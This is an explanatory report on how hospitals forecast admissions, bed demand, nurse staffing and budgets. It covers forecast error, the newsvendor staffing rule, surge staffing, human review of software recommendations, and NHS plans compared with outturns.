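# Human oversight of algorithmic forecasts in hospital planning

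## What do hospitals forecast, and who acts on the forecasts?

Hospitals forecast patient numbers, workloads and costs so that they have beds, staff and money ready in time. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) reports that most hospitals predict emergency admissions from a rolling average for each day of the week, so next Monday's figure is the mean of recent Mondays. Some forecasts now come from statistical models and machine learning, in which a program fits patterns to past records.

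Planners turn forecasts into decisions about beds, staff or money. A planner may be an administrator, a nurse manager, a finance officer or a bed manager, who finds beds for arriving patients. Tello, Reich and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine learning based forecast for the prediction of inpatient bed demand* that a hospital with more beds than patients pays to staff empty ones, while a hospital with too few keeps patients waiting in the emergency department. Poor estimates of emergency admissions can also force a hospital to cancel planned operations, according to *Can we accurately forecast non-elective bed occupancy and admissions in the NHS?*, a study of the North Bristol hospital trust in England.

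The table lists the main quantities that hospitals forecast. The horizon is how far ahead a forecast extends, and the census is the number of patients in a hospital or unit at a given time.

| Quantity | Usual horizon | Decision it feeds | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency arrivals | Hours to three weeks | Emergency department shifts, extra treatment space | Emergency department managers |
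| Admissions | Four hours to three weeks | Beds to hold for emergency patients, operations to keep or postpone | Bed managers |
| Census | One day to one week | Beds to open, nurses per ward | Bed managers, nurse managers |
| Discharges | Same day to three days | Beds to promise to waiting patients | Bed managers, charge nurses |
| Length of stay | Days to weeks | Spacing of planned admissions | Administrators |
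| Operating time | Days to weeks | Operating lists, operating room staff | Operating room managers |
| Nursing hours | One shift to several weeks | Rosters, overtime, temporary nurses | Nurse managers |
| Cost | One year | Budgets and reserves | Finance officers |

How far ahead a forecast looks limits what a planner can do with it. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes a tool that predicts emergency admissions three weeks ahead and splits them by age. Three weeks is enough time to plan children's beds or change base staffing (the nurses scheduled weeks ahead). A six-hour forecast leaves time only for quick measures, such as surge staffing (extra nurses called in shortly before a shift). In *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues (2025) chose six hours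 for a hospital in the southeastern United States, where the patient flow team needs time to call in staff and set up treatment spaces in hallways. They also built a second model to predict the next day's average crowding.

A census forecast also depends on when patients leave, which is best predicted from their records. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* reports that medication, antibiotics and the pressure on beds predicted discharge best. A switch to oral drugs, for instance, usually means that a patient is getting better. Performance levelled off after the 200 most useful of 1,152 variables were included.

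### Reading a forecast and its error

A point forecast is a single predicted number, such as 104 patients tomorrow. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the actual number with a stated probability, such as 95%. Here are four invented days at a small hospital:

| Day | Point forecast | 95% prediction interval | Actual census | Miss | Miss as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
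| Monday | 104 | 92–116 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Tuesday | 115 | 103–127 | 125 | 10 | 8% |
| Wednesday | 126 | 114–138 | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Thursday | 118 | 106–130 | 118 | 0 | 0% |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. Here it is (4 + 10 + 6 + 0) / 4 = 5 patients. If direction counted, the misses would add up to zero, because the forecasts were 4 too high, 10 too low, 6 too high and exact. The mean absolute percentage error is the average of the last column, which is 4.25%.

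A bed manager who looks only at the point forecast can miss a possible shortage. If the hospital has 110 staffed beds on Monday, the forecast of 104 leaves six to spare, but the interval runs to 116, so the beds could run out.

Percentage errors mislead when readers compare forecasts of different things. King and colleagues' model predicted emergency admissions over the eight hours after 16:00 with a mean absolute error of 4.0 admissions, or 17%, compared with 6.5 admissions, or 32%, for the rolling average. Tello and colleagues' model predicted the next day's bed demand for a whole hospital with an error of 3.8 beds, or 1.1%. The two models were off by about the same number of patients, but the percentages differ because a hospital admits at most a few dozen emergency patients in an evening, while about 340 patients occupied beds in the other hospital.

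A model's average error can also understate its error on the days that planners care about most. The six-hour model of Vural and colleagues missed the number of people in the waiting room by 4.2 on average, but by 15.6 when 48 or more people were waiting.

### One forecast through a hospital day

Tello and colleagues built their model at Geisinger Medical Center in Danville, Pennsylvania, which has about 350 staffed adult beds and often runs more than 90% full. The forecast starts from a count of bed demand, defined as the number of patients who are in inpatient beds or who should be in one but are waiting elsewhere, such as in the emergency department or the surgical recovery unit. Counting only occupied beds would miss demand that keeps rising after the hospital is full.

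The model uses demand over the past few days and on the same weekday a week earlier, along with the previous day's medical, surgical and midnight censuses. It first assigns the coming day to one of five groups of days with similar demand, then applies a regression formula fitted only to that group. The hospital's servers rerun the trained model daily on new data, and a dashboard can show the result to the managers who run beds, operating rooms and staffing.

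Hospitals commonly decide how to act on forecasts at a capacity meeting, where managers compare the number of patients they expect with the number of staffed beds. At Geisinger, the placement team does this. Tello and colleagues write that when the forecast is high, managers can speed up the discharge of less sick patients, postpone planned operations or move them to affiliated hospitals nearby, and order nursing overtime one to three days ahead. Ordering overtime early helps the hospital avoid using expensive contract nurses. When the forecast is low, managers can avoid overstaffing and perhaps give more patients a private room.

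Managers could take any of these steps, but the study has no figures on how often they did or what came of them. It measured the error of the forecasts over four test weeks. The error depends heavily on when a manager has to decide. It averaged 3.8 beds one day ahead and 4.9 beds two days ahead. In a version without weekend data, where the two-day forecast for Monday had to start from Thursday's numbers, it rose to 11.6 beds. A manager who sets Monday's overtime on Thursday should expect an error closer to 11.6 beds.

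Other hospitals refresh the forecast several times a day. At University College London Hospitals, bed planners asked King and colleagues for forecasts at 06:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 22:00, to match their own capacity reports. Each time, a program reads the live record of every patient in the emergency department and estimates that patient's chance of admission from details such as age, test results and consultations with specialists. It combines these chances into a probability for each possible number of admissions in the next four or eight hours, allowing for people who have not yet arrived, and emails the result to the bed planners.

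Nurse managers at Cleveland Clinic use a shared screen that shows open beds, the nurses on each unit, and nursing projections for the shift, the week or the month. They previously compiled the figures by hand, through phone calls and improvised meetings. The clinic praises the time saved but gives no measurements of it.

### Advice, adjustment and approval

A planner can stand in three different places relative to a forecast.

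Bed planners can treat a forecast as advice, as they do with the London email, which gives them a range of likely admissions and leaves them to decide what to do. The form of the advice matters. *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Manage Patient Flow in Emergency Department* describes a bed manager at a university hospital who at first received a prediction for each patient and began looking for beds for people who then went home. The developers switched to two totals, a minimum that counted only the clear-cut admissions and a maximum that also included the doubtful ones. Emergency physicians kept the final decision on where each patient went.

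An adjustment is a change a planner makes to a forecast before anyone uses it. If a nurse manager raises a forecast from 104 to 112, the staffing calculation uses 112. A planner can also change the model's inputs. Geisinger's earlier forecasting tool, a simulation, let users enter planned changes to the surgical schedule and then re-estimated bed demand.

Some systems turn a forecast into a recommended action, which the planner either accepts or overrides by making a different decision. *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI*, from NHS AI Lab, describes a proof of concept at Kettering General Hospital in England that predicted demand and suggested bed allocations to the bed management team. HCA Healthcare, a US hospital chain, uses a system of this type to schedule nurses. Vendors are also moving toward such systems. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026)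 reports on a product that forecasts capacity problems up to 72 hours ahead, recalculates each patient's likely discharge day every hour, and gives charge nurses and unit managers a ranked list of recommended actions. Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems will be the first to install it, so there are no results yet.

If a busy planner does nothing, advice from a forecasting system has no effect on the hospital, but a plan the system has drawn up may go ahead unexamined.

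In all three positions, the case for having a human rests largely on private information, meaning relevant facts that the planner knows and the model does not use. For example, the newer Geisinger model uses past demand and past census as inputs, but not the surgical schedule. A bed manager who knows that the surgeons have moved half of Thursday's operations to another hospital therefore has private information about Thursday.

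Over-reliance means following a model's output when the planner had reason to depart from it. For example, a nurse manager might hear at noon that a neighbouring hospital has closed its emergency department, but still send two nurses home because the morning forecast was low. Under-reliance means departing from the output when following it would have given a better result. A bed manager might add ten patients to every Monday forecast because of one bad Monday last winter, and so keep opening beds that stay empty.

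Over-reliance depends on what the planner knew at the time, but under-reliance can be identified only once the actual census is known. A single override that turns out badly may still have been a sensible decision, so judging a planner fairly requires looking at a series of cases.

### How many hospitals use such forecasts?

The newest national survey shows that most US hospitals use predictive software, but it does not report planning uses separately. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2025 answers from 2,203 hospitals. Of these, 69% used predictive AI of some kind and 53% used AI to help with scheduling. The questionnaire's examples of scheduling help were predicting missed appointments and the use of operating room time. It did not list forecasts of census or nurse demand among the uses of AI.

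*AI Adoption and Hospital Performance* (Aydin, Agac and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier survey, from 2022, 19.5% of the 2,979 hospitals with complete data used AI to predict patient demand and 19.2% used it for staff scheduling. It also gives 19.5% for a third item, which it labels patient safety and nursing operations. *How Are US Hospitals Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Bin Abdul Baten) lists the fifth purpose in the same survey as predicting staffing needs, which fits that item's code better. The same paper reports that only 18.7% of hospitals, or 1,107, used AI for any of the five purposes, which implies a base of about 5,900, roughly twice that of the first paper. One hospital in five is therefore a rough figure for 2022 and probably a high one, and adoption has grown since.

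On testing, the best recent source is a US government data brief. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024. The gap between kinds of hospital was wide: 86% of those in multi-hospital systems used it and 37% of independent ones. Among users:

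| Check, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

A *Health Affairs* paper by Nong and colleagues, summarised by the University of Minnesota, found that in 2023, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked them for accuracy and 44% had checked for bias. The data brief gives higher figures for the same year, 80% and 73%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the paper's accuracy figure refers to tests on the hospital's own data. Most of the difference seems to come from how many of its models a hospital must have tested to be counted, since the brief's shares for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, 63% and 44%, nearly match the paper's.

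We can learn little about planning forecasts from either set of numbers. In 2024, 92% of predictive AI users applied it to inpatients' health risks. A hospital that tested its sepsis alarm but never its scheduling model would still count as having tested some models. Fierce Healthcare also reports that hospitals using models for inpatient risk were more likely to test them locally than those using them for outpatient follow-up.

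England's three-week emergency forecast is a planning tool open to every hospital trust. *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*, a UK government press release of December 2025, reports 170 active users a month across 50 organisations. That is an average of between three and four people in each.

Forecasts of nurse staffing have been researched more than they have been used. *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, a review that included 14 primary studies, found that machine learning was the most common technology, used mainly to predict workforce demand and staffing. But *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* notes that most of the evidence on AI in workforce planning comes from modelling, prototypes and opinion surveys, and little comes from organisations that use such forecasts throughout.

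## How does a demand forecast become a number of beds or nurses?

A planner uses a staffing ratio to convert a census forecast into a number of nurses. In an example from the teaching case *Developing Data-Driven 24/7 Nurse Staffing and Shift Scheduling Plans*, a unit that allows at most four patients per nurse needs 10 nurses for 40 patients. Even with a very accurate forecast, staffing cannot match the census exactly, because the census changes from hour to hour while nurses work shifts of 8 or 12 hours.

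The ratio gives the number of nurses the unit can expect to need, which is seldom the best number to schedule. If a forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, a planner who schedules the forecast number will run short on about half the shifts. Scheduling that number makes sense only if being one nurse short is no worse than having one too many.

### A rule for unequal costs

Deciding how many nurses to schedule from an uncertain forecast is a case of what economists call the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let cu be the cost of being one nurse short for a shift, and co the cost of having one too many.

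Suppose a planner has scheduled n nurses and is considering one more. Let F(n) be the probability that the unit needs n nurses or fewer. With probability F(n), the extra nurse is unnecessary and costs co. With probability 1 − F(n), the extra nurse prevents a shortage and saves cu. Adding the nurse is worthwhile as long as

cu × (1 − F(n)) > co × F(n).

The best plan is the point where the two sides are equal, which rearranges to

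F(n) = cu / (cu + co).

The planner should therefore staff to the level that need stays below with probability cu/(cu + co).

For example, suppose a unit is forecast to need 20 nurses. The forecast errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 3, so the actual need falls between 17 and 23 on about two-thirds of shifts. If a shortage is four times as costly as a surplus, the ratio is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. On a normal curve, 80% of outcomes lie below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the plan is 20 + 0.84 × 3, or about 22.5 nurses. Rounding to 22 or 23 makes almost no difference to the expected cost of shortages and surpluses, but scheduling only 20 would raise that cost by about 40%.

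The plan moves with the cost ratio and with the accuracy of the forecast:

| Cost of a shortage compared with a surplus | Probability of having enough nurses | Plan if standard deviation is 3 | Plan if standard deviation is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| Equal | 50% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 times | 67% | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 times | 80% | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| 9 times | 90% | 23.8 | 21.9 |
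| 19 times | 95% | 24.9 | 22.5 |

With a more accurate forecast, the hospital can keep a smaller buffer without running short more often. The rule also applies to beds, where the planner weighs holding a bed empty against keeping a patient waiting in the emergency department.

*Nurse staffing under demand uncertainty* applies the rule to permanent nursing posts, and *The Timing of Staffing Decisions in Hospital Operating Rooms* applies it to operating room nurses. *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (2025) found that schedules built for average demand cost more than schedules built for a range of possible demands.

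The simple version of the rule treats every missing nurse as equally harmful, although the third missing nurse probably does more harm than the first. It also assumes that the forecast is right on average, which can be false. In *Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals* (2025), forecasts built on the past few weeks of data were too low while demand was rising and too high while it was falling, and using six weeks of data made the lag worse than using three.

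The share of nurses who miss a shift may also depend on how many are scheduled. *Nursevendor Problem* found that absence rates in a large urban emergency department were consistent with nurses avoiding shifts they expected to be heavy. Scheduling too few nurses may therefore increase absences and make the shortage worse.

### Why a planner needs the range

The rule requires the probability of each level of need, so it cannot be applied to a point forecast alone. The London admission forecasts described earlier give a probability for each possible number of admissions, so a bed planner can read off the 80% level.

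The range matters even more when the hospital's options change in steps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Development and Deployment of a Model for Hospital-level COVID-19 Associated Patient*, describe a hospital that can take 20 COVID-19 patients with its current capacity, 21 to 30 if it calls in more staff, and more than 30 only if it cancels scheduled procedures. Based on a point forecast of 25, the hospital would only call in more staff. But if the actual number varies around an average of 25 according to the Poisson distribution that the paper uses for such counts, there is about a 14% chance of more than 30 patients and a 19% chance of 20 or fewer.

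Yang and colleagues built their forecast for an academic medical centre in California in the summer of 2020. The centre's leaders wanted two weeks' notice before they might have to cancel operations. They asked for an alert, rather than an automatic cut-off, whenever the upper end of the prediction interval passed a preset level. They would then consider whether to cancel.

Intensive care planners have another reason to look at the forecast's range, because extra nurses take time to arrive. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) tested a staffing rule that adjusts the demand estimate for uncertainty and for this delay. In simulations using real intensive care records, the rule led to fewer shortages than plans that ignored uncertainty or only reacted to events. The simulations treated all nurses as interchangeable and did not account for differences in how ill patients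 were.

### Who should set the cost ratio?

Anyone can later check an analyst's demand estimate against the actual census, but census data cannot show how much worse a shortage is than a surplus. A shortage exhausts nurses and can lead to fatal mistakes, while a surplus uses up money that could have paid for other care. Weighing these harms is a value judgement, which a person with authority over the unit should make openly and answer for.

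In the example above, judging the ratio to be 9 rather than 4 adds 1.3 nurses per shift. At $45 an hour and two 12-hour shifts a day, this costs about $520,000 a year for one unit.

Planners who have never heard of the rule still choose a ratio between the harm of a shortage and the harm of a surplus. A nurse manager who schedules 20 nurses whenever the forecast is 20 is treating the two as equally bad, while one who schedules 25 for the same forecast is treating a shortage as about 20 times as bad as a surplus. A hospital can work backwards from past schedules to find the ratios its planners have been assuming, and to check whether two managers with similar units have been assuming different ones.

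### How buffers add up unseen

When nobody is responsible for the cost ratio, several people may each add a buffer. Suppose an analyst, a nurse manager and a director all believe that a shortage is four times as costly as a surplus. The analyst applies the rule and passes on 22.5 nurses as "the forecast". The manager mistakes this for the expected need and adds another 2.5 nurses, and the director does the same, which brings the total to 27.5.

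| Who last changed the number | Nurses | Shifts with a shortage | Implied cost of a shortage compared with a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.0 | 50% | Equal |
| Analyst | 22.5 | 20% | 4 times |
| Nurse manager | 25.0 | 5% | About 21 times |
| Director | 27.6 | 0.6% | About 170 times |

All three added a buffer for the same sound reason, but together the buffers made the plan more cautious than any of them thinks is right. The unit now has 7.6 surplus nurses on an average shift, compared with 2.9 if only the analyst had added a buffer. The buffers also distort the record of the forecast's accuracy, because later reviewers could mistake the padded figure for the forecast, find it nearly always too high, and blame the model.

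The remedy is to pass the forecast along unchanged, with its range, and add the buffer once, at a step everyone knows about.

### Base and surge staffing

A hospital can set its staffing level in stages. In *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, Hu, Chan and Dong (2025) model a planner who sets base staffing weeks ahead and adds surge staffing shortly before the shift. They used a year of data from an adult emergency department in New York that treats more than 90,000 patients a year and fixes its nursing schedules four to eight weeks ahead.

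Weeks before a shift, the planner knows little more than the day of the week and whether it is a day or night shift. Averages based on these two facts accounted for 88% of the variation in arrivals per shift. Just before the shift, the planner also knows how many patients came recently, how ill they were, what weather to expect and how often people in the state recently searched online for "flu". Adding this information raised the figure to 91% and reduced the typical error from 15.9 to 14.0 patients. A hospital that has to call nurses the day before would have older information and a somewhat less accurate forecast.

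Waiting for better information helps only if some of the variation in arrivals is predictable. Even if the average number of arrivals were known exactly, chance would make the actual number vary, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. Wednesday day shifts averaged 187 arrivals, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 14, but the actual figure was 24. A forecast made closer to the shift can predict part of the extra variation, because some Wednesdays are busier for reasons such as flu or weather.

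Hu and colleagues write the arrival rate for a shift as λ + λ^α × X, where λ is the average rate, X is a random quantity that averages zero, and α measures how quickly the uncertainty grows with the size of the department. Surge staffing saves most when α is above 0.5, because the uncertainty in the rate then grows faster than chance variation, which grows as λ^0.5. They estimated α at 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.99.

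The newsvendor rule also sets the base level, with different costs. Hu and colleagues assume that a base nurse costs $45 an hour and a surge nurse $67.50. If surge nurses can fill any gap, being one base nurse short costs the difference of $22.50, while having one too many costs the full $45. The ratio is 22.50/(22.50 + 45), or one-third. The hospital should therefore schedule enough base nurses to meet demand on only a third of shifts and call in surge nurses on the other two-thirds. In the unit with a point forecast of 20 nurses, the base level is 18.7.

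A comparison for that unit shows why waiting can be cheaper despite the higher wage:

| Plan for a 12-hour shift | Average wage cost | Average surplus | Shifts with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 nurses, all scheduled weeks ahead | $12,420 | 3.2 nurses | 16% |
| 19 base nurses, plus surge nurses as needed | About $11,690 | 0.8 nurses | None |

Under the second plan, the hospital pays more for each nurse called in late but pays for fewer idle nurses. These invented figures make the plan look better than it is, because they assume that the planner knows the exact need before the shift and can always find surge nurses. They also include only wages. Being called in at short notice is hard on nurses, and a hospital that takes this into account should treat a surge nurse as costing more than $67.50. If it set that cost at three times the base wage, it would schedule 21.3 base nurses and call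 in surge nurses on only a third of shifts.

Hu and colleagues tested a fuller version, which allows for errors in the late forecast, by simulating the New York department over 52 weeks. Base and surge staffing met the same service targets as a plan that scheduled everyone in advance, but cost 9.8% to 16.5% less, saving $1.6 million to $3.1 million a year. The saving was smallest when the target was for fewer than 2% of patients to leave without being seen.

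This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the planner decides right before the shift, that surge nurses are always available and as effective as base nurses, and that everyone turns up. The researchers also fitted and tested the late forecast on the same year of data. The plan used the number of patients already in the department as well, so the saving cannot all be credited to the forecast of arrivals. Most importantly, the comparison plan could not call in anyone, whereas managers at the real hospital already did so on their own judgement. The saving over the hospital's actual practice is therefore unknown, and probably smaller. Hackensack University Medical Center has since tried the approach, according to Columbia Business School's *AI Driven Nurse Staffing Can Cut Costs and Maintain Patient Access*.

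The same study shows that treating a late forecast as exact can raise costs. In one set of simulations, Hu and colleagues made the late forecast gradually less accurate. Once the standard deviation of its error reached half that of demand, a surge plan that ignored the error cost more than scheduling everyone in advance. A plan that allowed for the error remained cheaper throughout.

*Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) replaces the formulas with simulations run in advance. These produce a table where a manager can look up how many surge nurses to call for a given arrival rate. In a case study of nurse staffing, the method cost 8% to 13% less than a leading alternative. It still assumes that the manager knows the arrival rate exactly before each shift, and Yang and Shen leave forecast errors to future work.

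### From forecast to recommendation

Some hospitals have software that does these calculations and recommends a plan. *Delta Coverage* (Helm, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Indiana University Health, a group of 16 hospitals, that helps assign nurses who can move between hospitals at short notice. Every Monday, the software uses a 21-day forecast to recommend which nurses to put on call for travel during a week that begins about two weeks later. At 4 a.m. each day, it updates the forecast and recommends which nurses to send where the next day.

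The forecasting model generates many possible paths for the number of patients at each hospital. A second program converts patient numbers into the number of nurses needed, at one nurse for every two intensive care patients or four ordinary ward patients. It then looks for the staffing plan with the lowest expected cost across all the paths. The costs include understaffing, travel and extra pay. People adjust these costs, and raising the cost of travel, for example, leads to plans that move nurses less. The designers also had to add some rules themselves, such as requiring a shift at the home hospital between two trips and sharing nurses fairly between urban and rural hospitals.

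In a six-week pilot in 2023, ten nurses moved among six hospitals. Helm and colleagues estimate that this reduced understaffing by 17%, compared with 4% if the group had hired ten nurses who each stayed at one hospital. That difference mainly shows the value of nurses who can move. The software's value is easier to judge from a few weeks before the pilot, when managers moved the nurses without it. Understaffing fell by 1.2%, while following the software's stored recommendations would have reduced it by 9.4%. Because nobody made the recommended moves, the 9.4% figure doesn't account for problems that might have occurred in carrying them out.

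The programme's manager still tells the nurses where they will be on call and sends them out each day, working from the recommendations. The software logs its inputs and outputs so that people can later reconstruct what the manager saw when making a decision, since the hospitals' data systems may overwrite older figures.

Capacity dashboards leave more of the decision to hospital staff. *An Interactive Decision-Support Dashboard for Optimal Hospital Capacity Management* (Parker, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for the five hospitals of the Johns Hopkins Health System during the COVID-19 pandemic. The health system had defined six levels of surge capacity but had no set criteria for moving between them. The dashboard combined forecasts of admissions with a program that recommended when to change level and how many patients to send to other hospitals. Users could change the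 assumptions, test different scenarios and see new recommendations. A modelling group reported the results to hospital leaders every week, and managers and clinicians decided which patients to move.

In *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges*, Parker, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues (2024) calculated afterwards that a plan no hospital followed at the time, combining the right bed allocation with only 32 transfers over 63 days, could have cut the need for surge capacity by nearly 90%.

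Software can also recommend a bed for each patient. *Hospital-Wide Inpatient Flow Optimization* (Bertsimas and Pauphilet, 2023) simulated such a system for a hospital with about 600 beds. In the simulation, the system reduced placements in the wrong specialty by 24% and delays for emergency patients waiting for a bed by 35%. The program needs a numerical penalty for every possible placement, so somebody has to decide how many hours of waiting are worse than a bed on the wrong ward.

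A planner who receives a recommendation needs to know the cost ratio and safety margin already in it. In the Johns Hopkins program, for instance, decision-makers can set how strongly the plan guards against forecast errors. A bed manager who does not know that setting and opens four more beds than recommended as a precaution may be adding a second safety margin to the one already in the plan.

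## How do forecasts enter a hospital's budget?

Finance officers turn a forecast of patients into a forecast of spending. They multiply the expected volume of care by the resources each patient uses and by the price of those resources. Then they add fixed costs, such as building maintenance, which stay the same when a few more patients arrive:

cost = volume × resources per patient × price + fixed costs.

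A ward might expect 10,000 patient-days next year, where a patient-day is one patient in a bed for one day. If each patient-day takes 8 nursing hours at $50 an hour, nursing should cost 10,000 × 8 × $50 = $4.0 million.

Suppose the volume is 5% higher than forecast, at 10,500 patient-days. The ward needs 4,000 more nursing hours than it planned. Its own nurses already work all their contracted hours, so it buys the extra hours from an agency at $100 each. The ward overspends by $400,000, or 10%. This is twice the percentage error in the volume forecast because agency hours cost more than the ward's own.

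A year with 5% fewer patients than forecast does not make up for the extra spending. The ward would need 4,000 fewer hours, but it would still pay its contracted nurses and spend the full $4.0 million. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the ward will spend $4.2 million on average, even though its volume forecast is right on average. A finance officer who puts the expected volume into the formula will tend to budget too little, unless the ward can lend its spare nurses to other wards.

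An error of 5% is realistic. In *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy*, forecasts made 30 to 180 days ahead missed the daily number of occupied beds by 3.2% to 3.5% on average. An older paper, *Assessment of Time-Series Machine Learning Methods for Forecasting Hospital Discharge Volume*, tested forecasts a year ahead at two hospitals. The best model missed by 11.5 discharges a day at a hospital that averaged 149, or about 8%, and by 9% at the other. Daily misses partly cancel over a year, so the error in annual volume should be smaller. The extra staffing cost cancels less, because a ward pays agency rates on busy days and doesn't recover that money on quiet ones.

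### Splitting an overspend

Variance analysis divides an overspend into the parts due to volume, efficiency and price. The table shows these parts for the ward above and for a second case in which nurses also spend 8.2 hours on each patient-day instead of 8.

| Part | Calculation | At 8 hours | At 8.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Extra patient-days × planned hours × planned price | $200,000 | $200,000 |
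| Efficiency | Hours above plan for the actual volume × planned price | $0 | $105,000 |
| Price | Agency hours × extra price per hour | $200,000 | $305,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 | $610,000 |

These labels can mislead. In the first case, half of the overspend counts as price, although nobody negotiated a bad rate. The ward bought agency hours only because more patients came than forecast, so the volume error caused the whole $400,000. A director who reads only the price line might blame the nurse manager.

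An annual budget sets the ward's spending for 12 months. A rolling forecast is updated every month or quarter and always covers the same length of time ahead, often a year. After a busy first quarter, the ward's budget is still $4.0 million, but its rolling forecast should already be higher. If this earlier warning leaves time to recruit, 4,000 extra hours cost $200,000 at $50 an hour, instead of $400,000 at $100 an hour.

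In England, NHS hospitals report their spending against plan every month, and NHS England may step in when the gap is large. NHS England often approves these plans after the financial year has started in April. According to the National Audit Office's *NHS Financial Management and Sustainability* (2024), final plans for 2022–23 were not approved until June, and those for 2023–24 not until May. In November 2023, NHS England gave local organisations two weeks to redo their plans because of strikes.

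### Forecast, target and budget

A forecast is what a planner expects to happen, a target is what somebody wants to happen, and a budget is what somebody with authority allows the hospital to spend. For the ward above, a sensible forecast is $4.2 million. The hospital's director may want $3.9 million and authorise $4.0 million. These three numbers can differ, provided that everyone knows which is which. Planners should update the forecast whenever new information arrives, but only the director should change the budget.

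Managers have reasons to blur the three. A nurse manager who expects a cut may ask for $4.5 million while expecting to spend $4.2 million. If the finance director assumes that everyone pads their requests and therefore cuts each one by 7%, the padded request becomes about $4.2 million, and an honest request for $4.2 million becomes $3.9 million. Next year the honest manager will pad too, and the requests will no longer show the finance director what managers expect to spend.

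Planned savings can distort the figures in the other direction, making expected spending look too low. Suppose a ward's forecast spending is $4.2 million and its budget is $4.0 million. The manager can close the gap on paper by adding a line for $200,000 of savings. If the ward has an even chance of saving the full amount and otherwise saves nothing, its expected spending is $4.1 million, but the plan shows $4.0 million.

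The people who sign such plans often doubt them. England has 42 NHS systems, each made up of the NHS trusts in one area, including its hospitals, and the board that funds them. The National Audit Office surveyed the boards' chief financial officers. Of the 19 who replied, 13 thought the targets they had agreed for 2023–24 were unrealistic when they were set, and five thought they were realistic. Some described pressure to accept plans containing savings they knew were unlikely. Systems that planned for a deficit also faced more questioning than those that promised to break even, which encourages optimistic forecasts.

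Finance officers have an interest in saying their targets are too hard, and fewer than half of the boards are represented. But NHS Providers' *State of the provider sector*, a 2025 survey of trust leaders, asked for the target and the forecast separately and found a similar gap. Trusts had to save an average of 5.9% in 2025–26 and expected to save 5.2%. Among the 35% of respondents who thought their target was out of reach, the target was 6.6% and the forecast was 1.6 points lower. Their reasons included being forced to agree to unrealistic plans, high demand and a lack of money for redundancies.

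### What English hospitals planned and what they spent

Official accounts show how much plans changed before the year began, and how far the outturn (the actual result at the end of the year) differed from them. *Month 12 financial position 2025/26*, a paper by NHS England's interim chief financial officer (O'Mahony, 2026), provides the figures for 2025–26. The earlier figures come from the National Audit Office.

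| Year | Combined deficit in draft plans | In agreed plans | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Not reported | £99 million | £621 million |
| 2023–24 | £6.7 billion | £720 million | £1.4 billion |
| 2025–26 | £4.4 billion | Zero | £563 million |

The draft deficit for 2025–26 was £6.6 billion before national support for systems in deficit. The table uses £4.4 billion, which includes that support, because the outturn includes it too.

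The agreed plans were too optimistic in all three years, and neither they nor the drafts were pure forecasts. In 2023 the planned deficit shrank by about £6 billion between March and early May. Some of that may reflect real savings that systems found under pressure from NHS England, and some of the drafts were probably opening bids.

The outturn for 2023–24 does not show whether the draft or the agreed plan was the better forecast. It was closer to the agreed plan, which had the tougher figure, but the government added £1.7 billion during the year for pay deals and another £1.7 billion for the effects of strikes. Those payments eased the deficit but also covered costs that arose after planning.

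The misses are small relative to total spending. NHS England's *Financial performance report 2025/26* compares the £563 million with the £177 billion allocated to the systems, of which it is 0.3%. The national total also understates individual systems' misses because surpluses offset deficits. In 2022–23, 35 of the 42 systems planned to break even exactly, but only two did. Twenty ended the year in deficit and 20 in surplus.

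#### Savings in the plan and savings delivered

The record on savings is steadier. NHS systems delivered 92% of their planned savings in both 2023–24 (£7.3 billion of £7.9 billion) and 2025–26 (£10.2 billion of about £11 billion). O'Mahony also gives the 2025–26 plan as £11.2 billion, but the reported shortfall of £842 million fits the lower figure.

A finance officer can keep the full savings target in the budget and count only about 92% of it in the forecast. That figure is a national average from only two years, and a single hospital could do much worse, so the share of planned savings it has achieved in the past would be a better guide where that record exists.

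NHS England had rated £4.8 billion of the planned savings for 2025–26, or 44%, as high risk. Even if the entire shortfall came from that group, more than four-fifths of the high-risk savings were either achieved or replaced. A target that looks unrealistic as a forecast can still change what people do, and one of the most ambitious targets was met. HTN's *Finalised 2025/26 operating plan and next steps in NHSE May board meeting* (2025) reports a plan to cut the use of agency staff by 40%, and O'Mahony's figures show that agency spending fell from £2.1 billion to £1.2 billion, or 43%.

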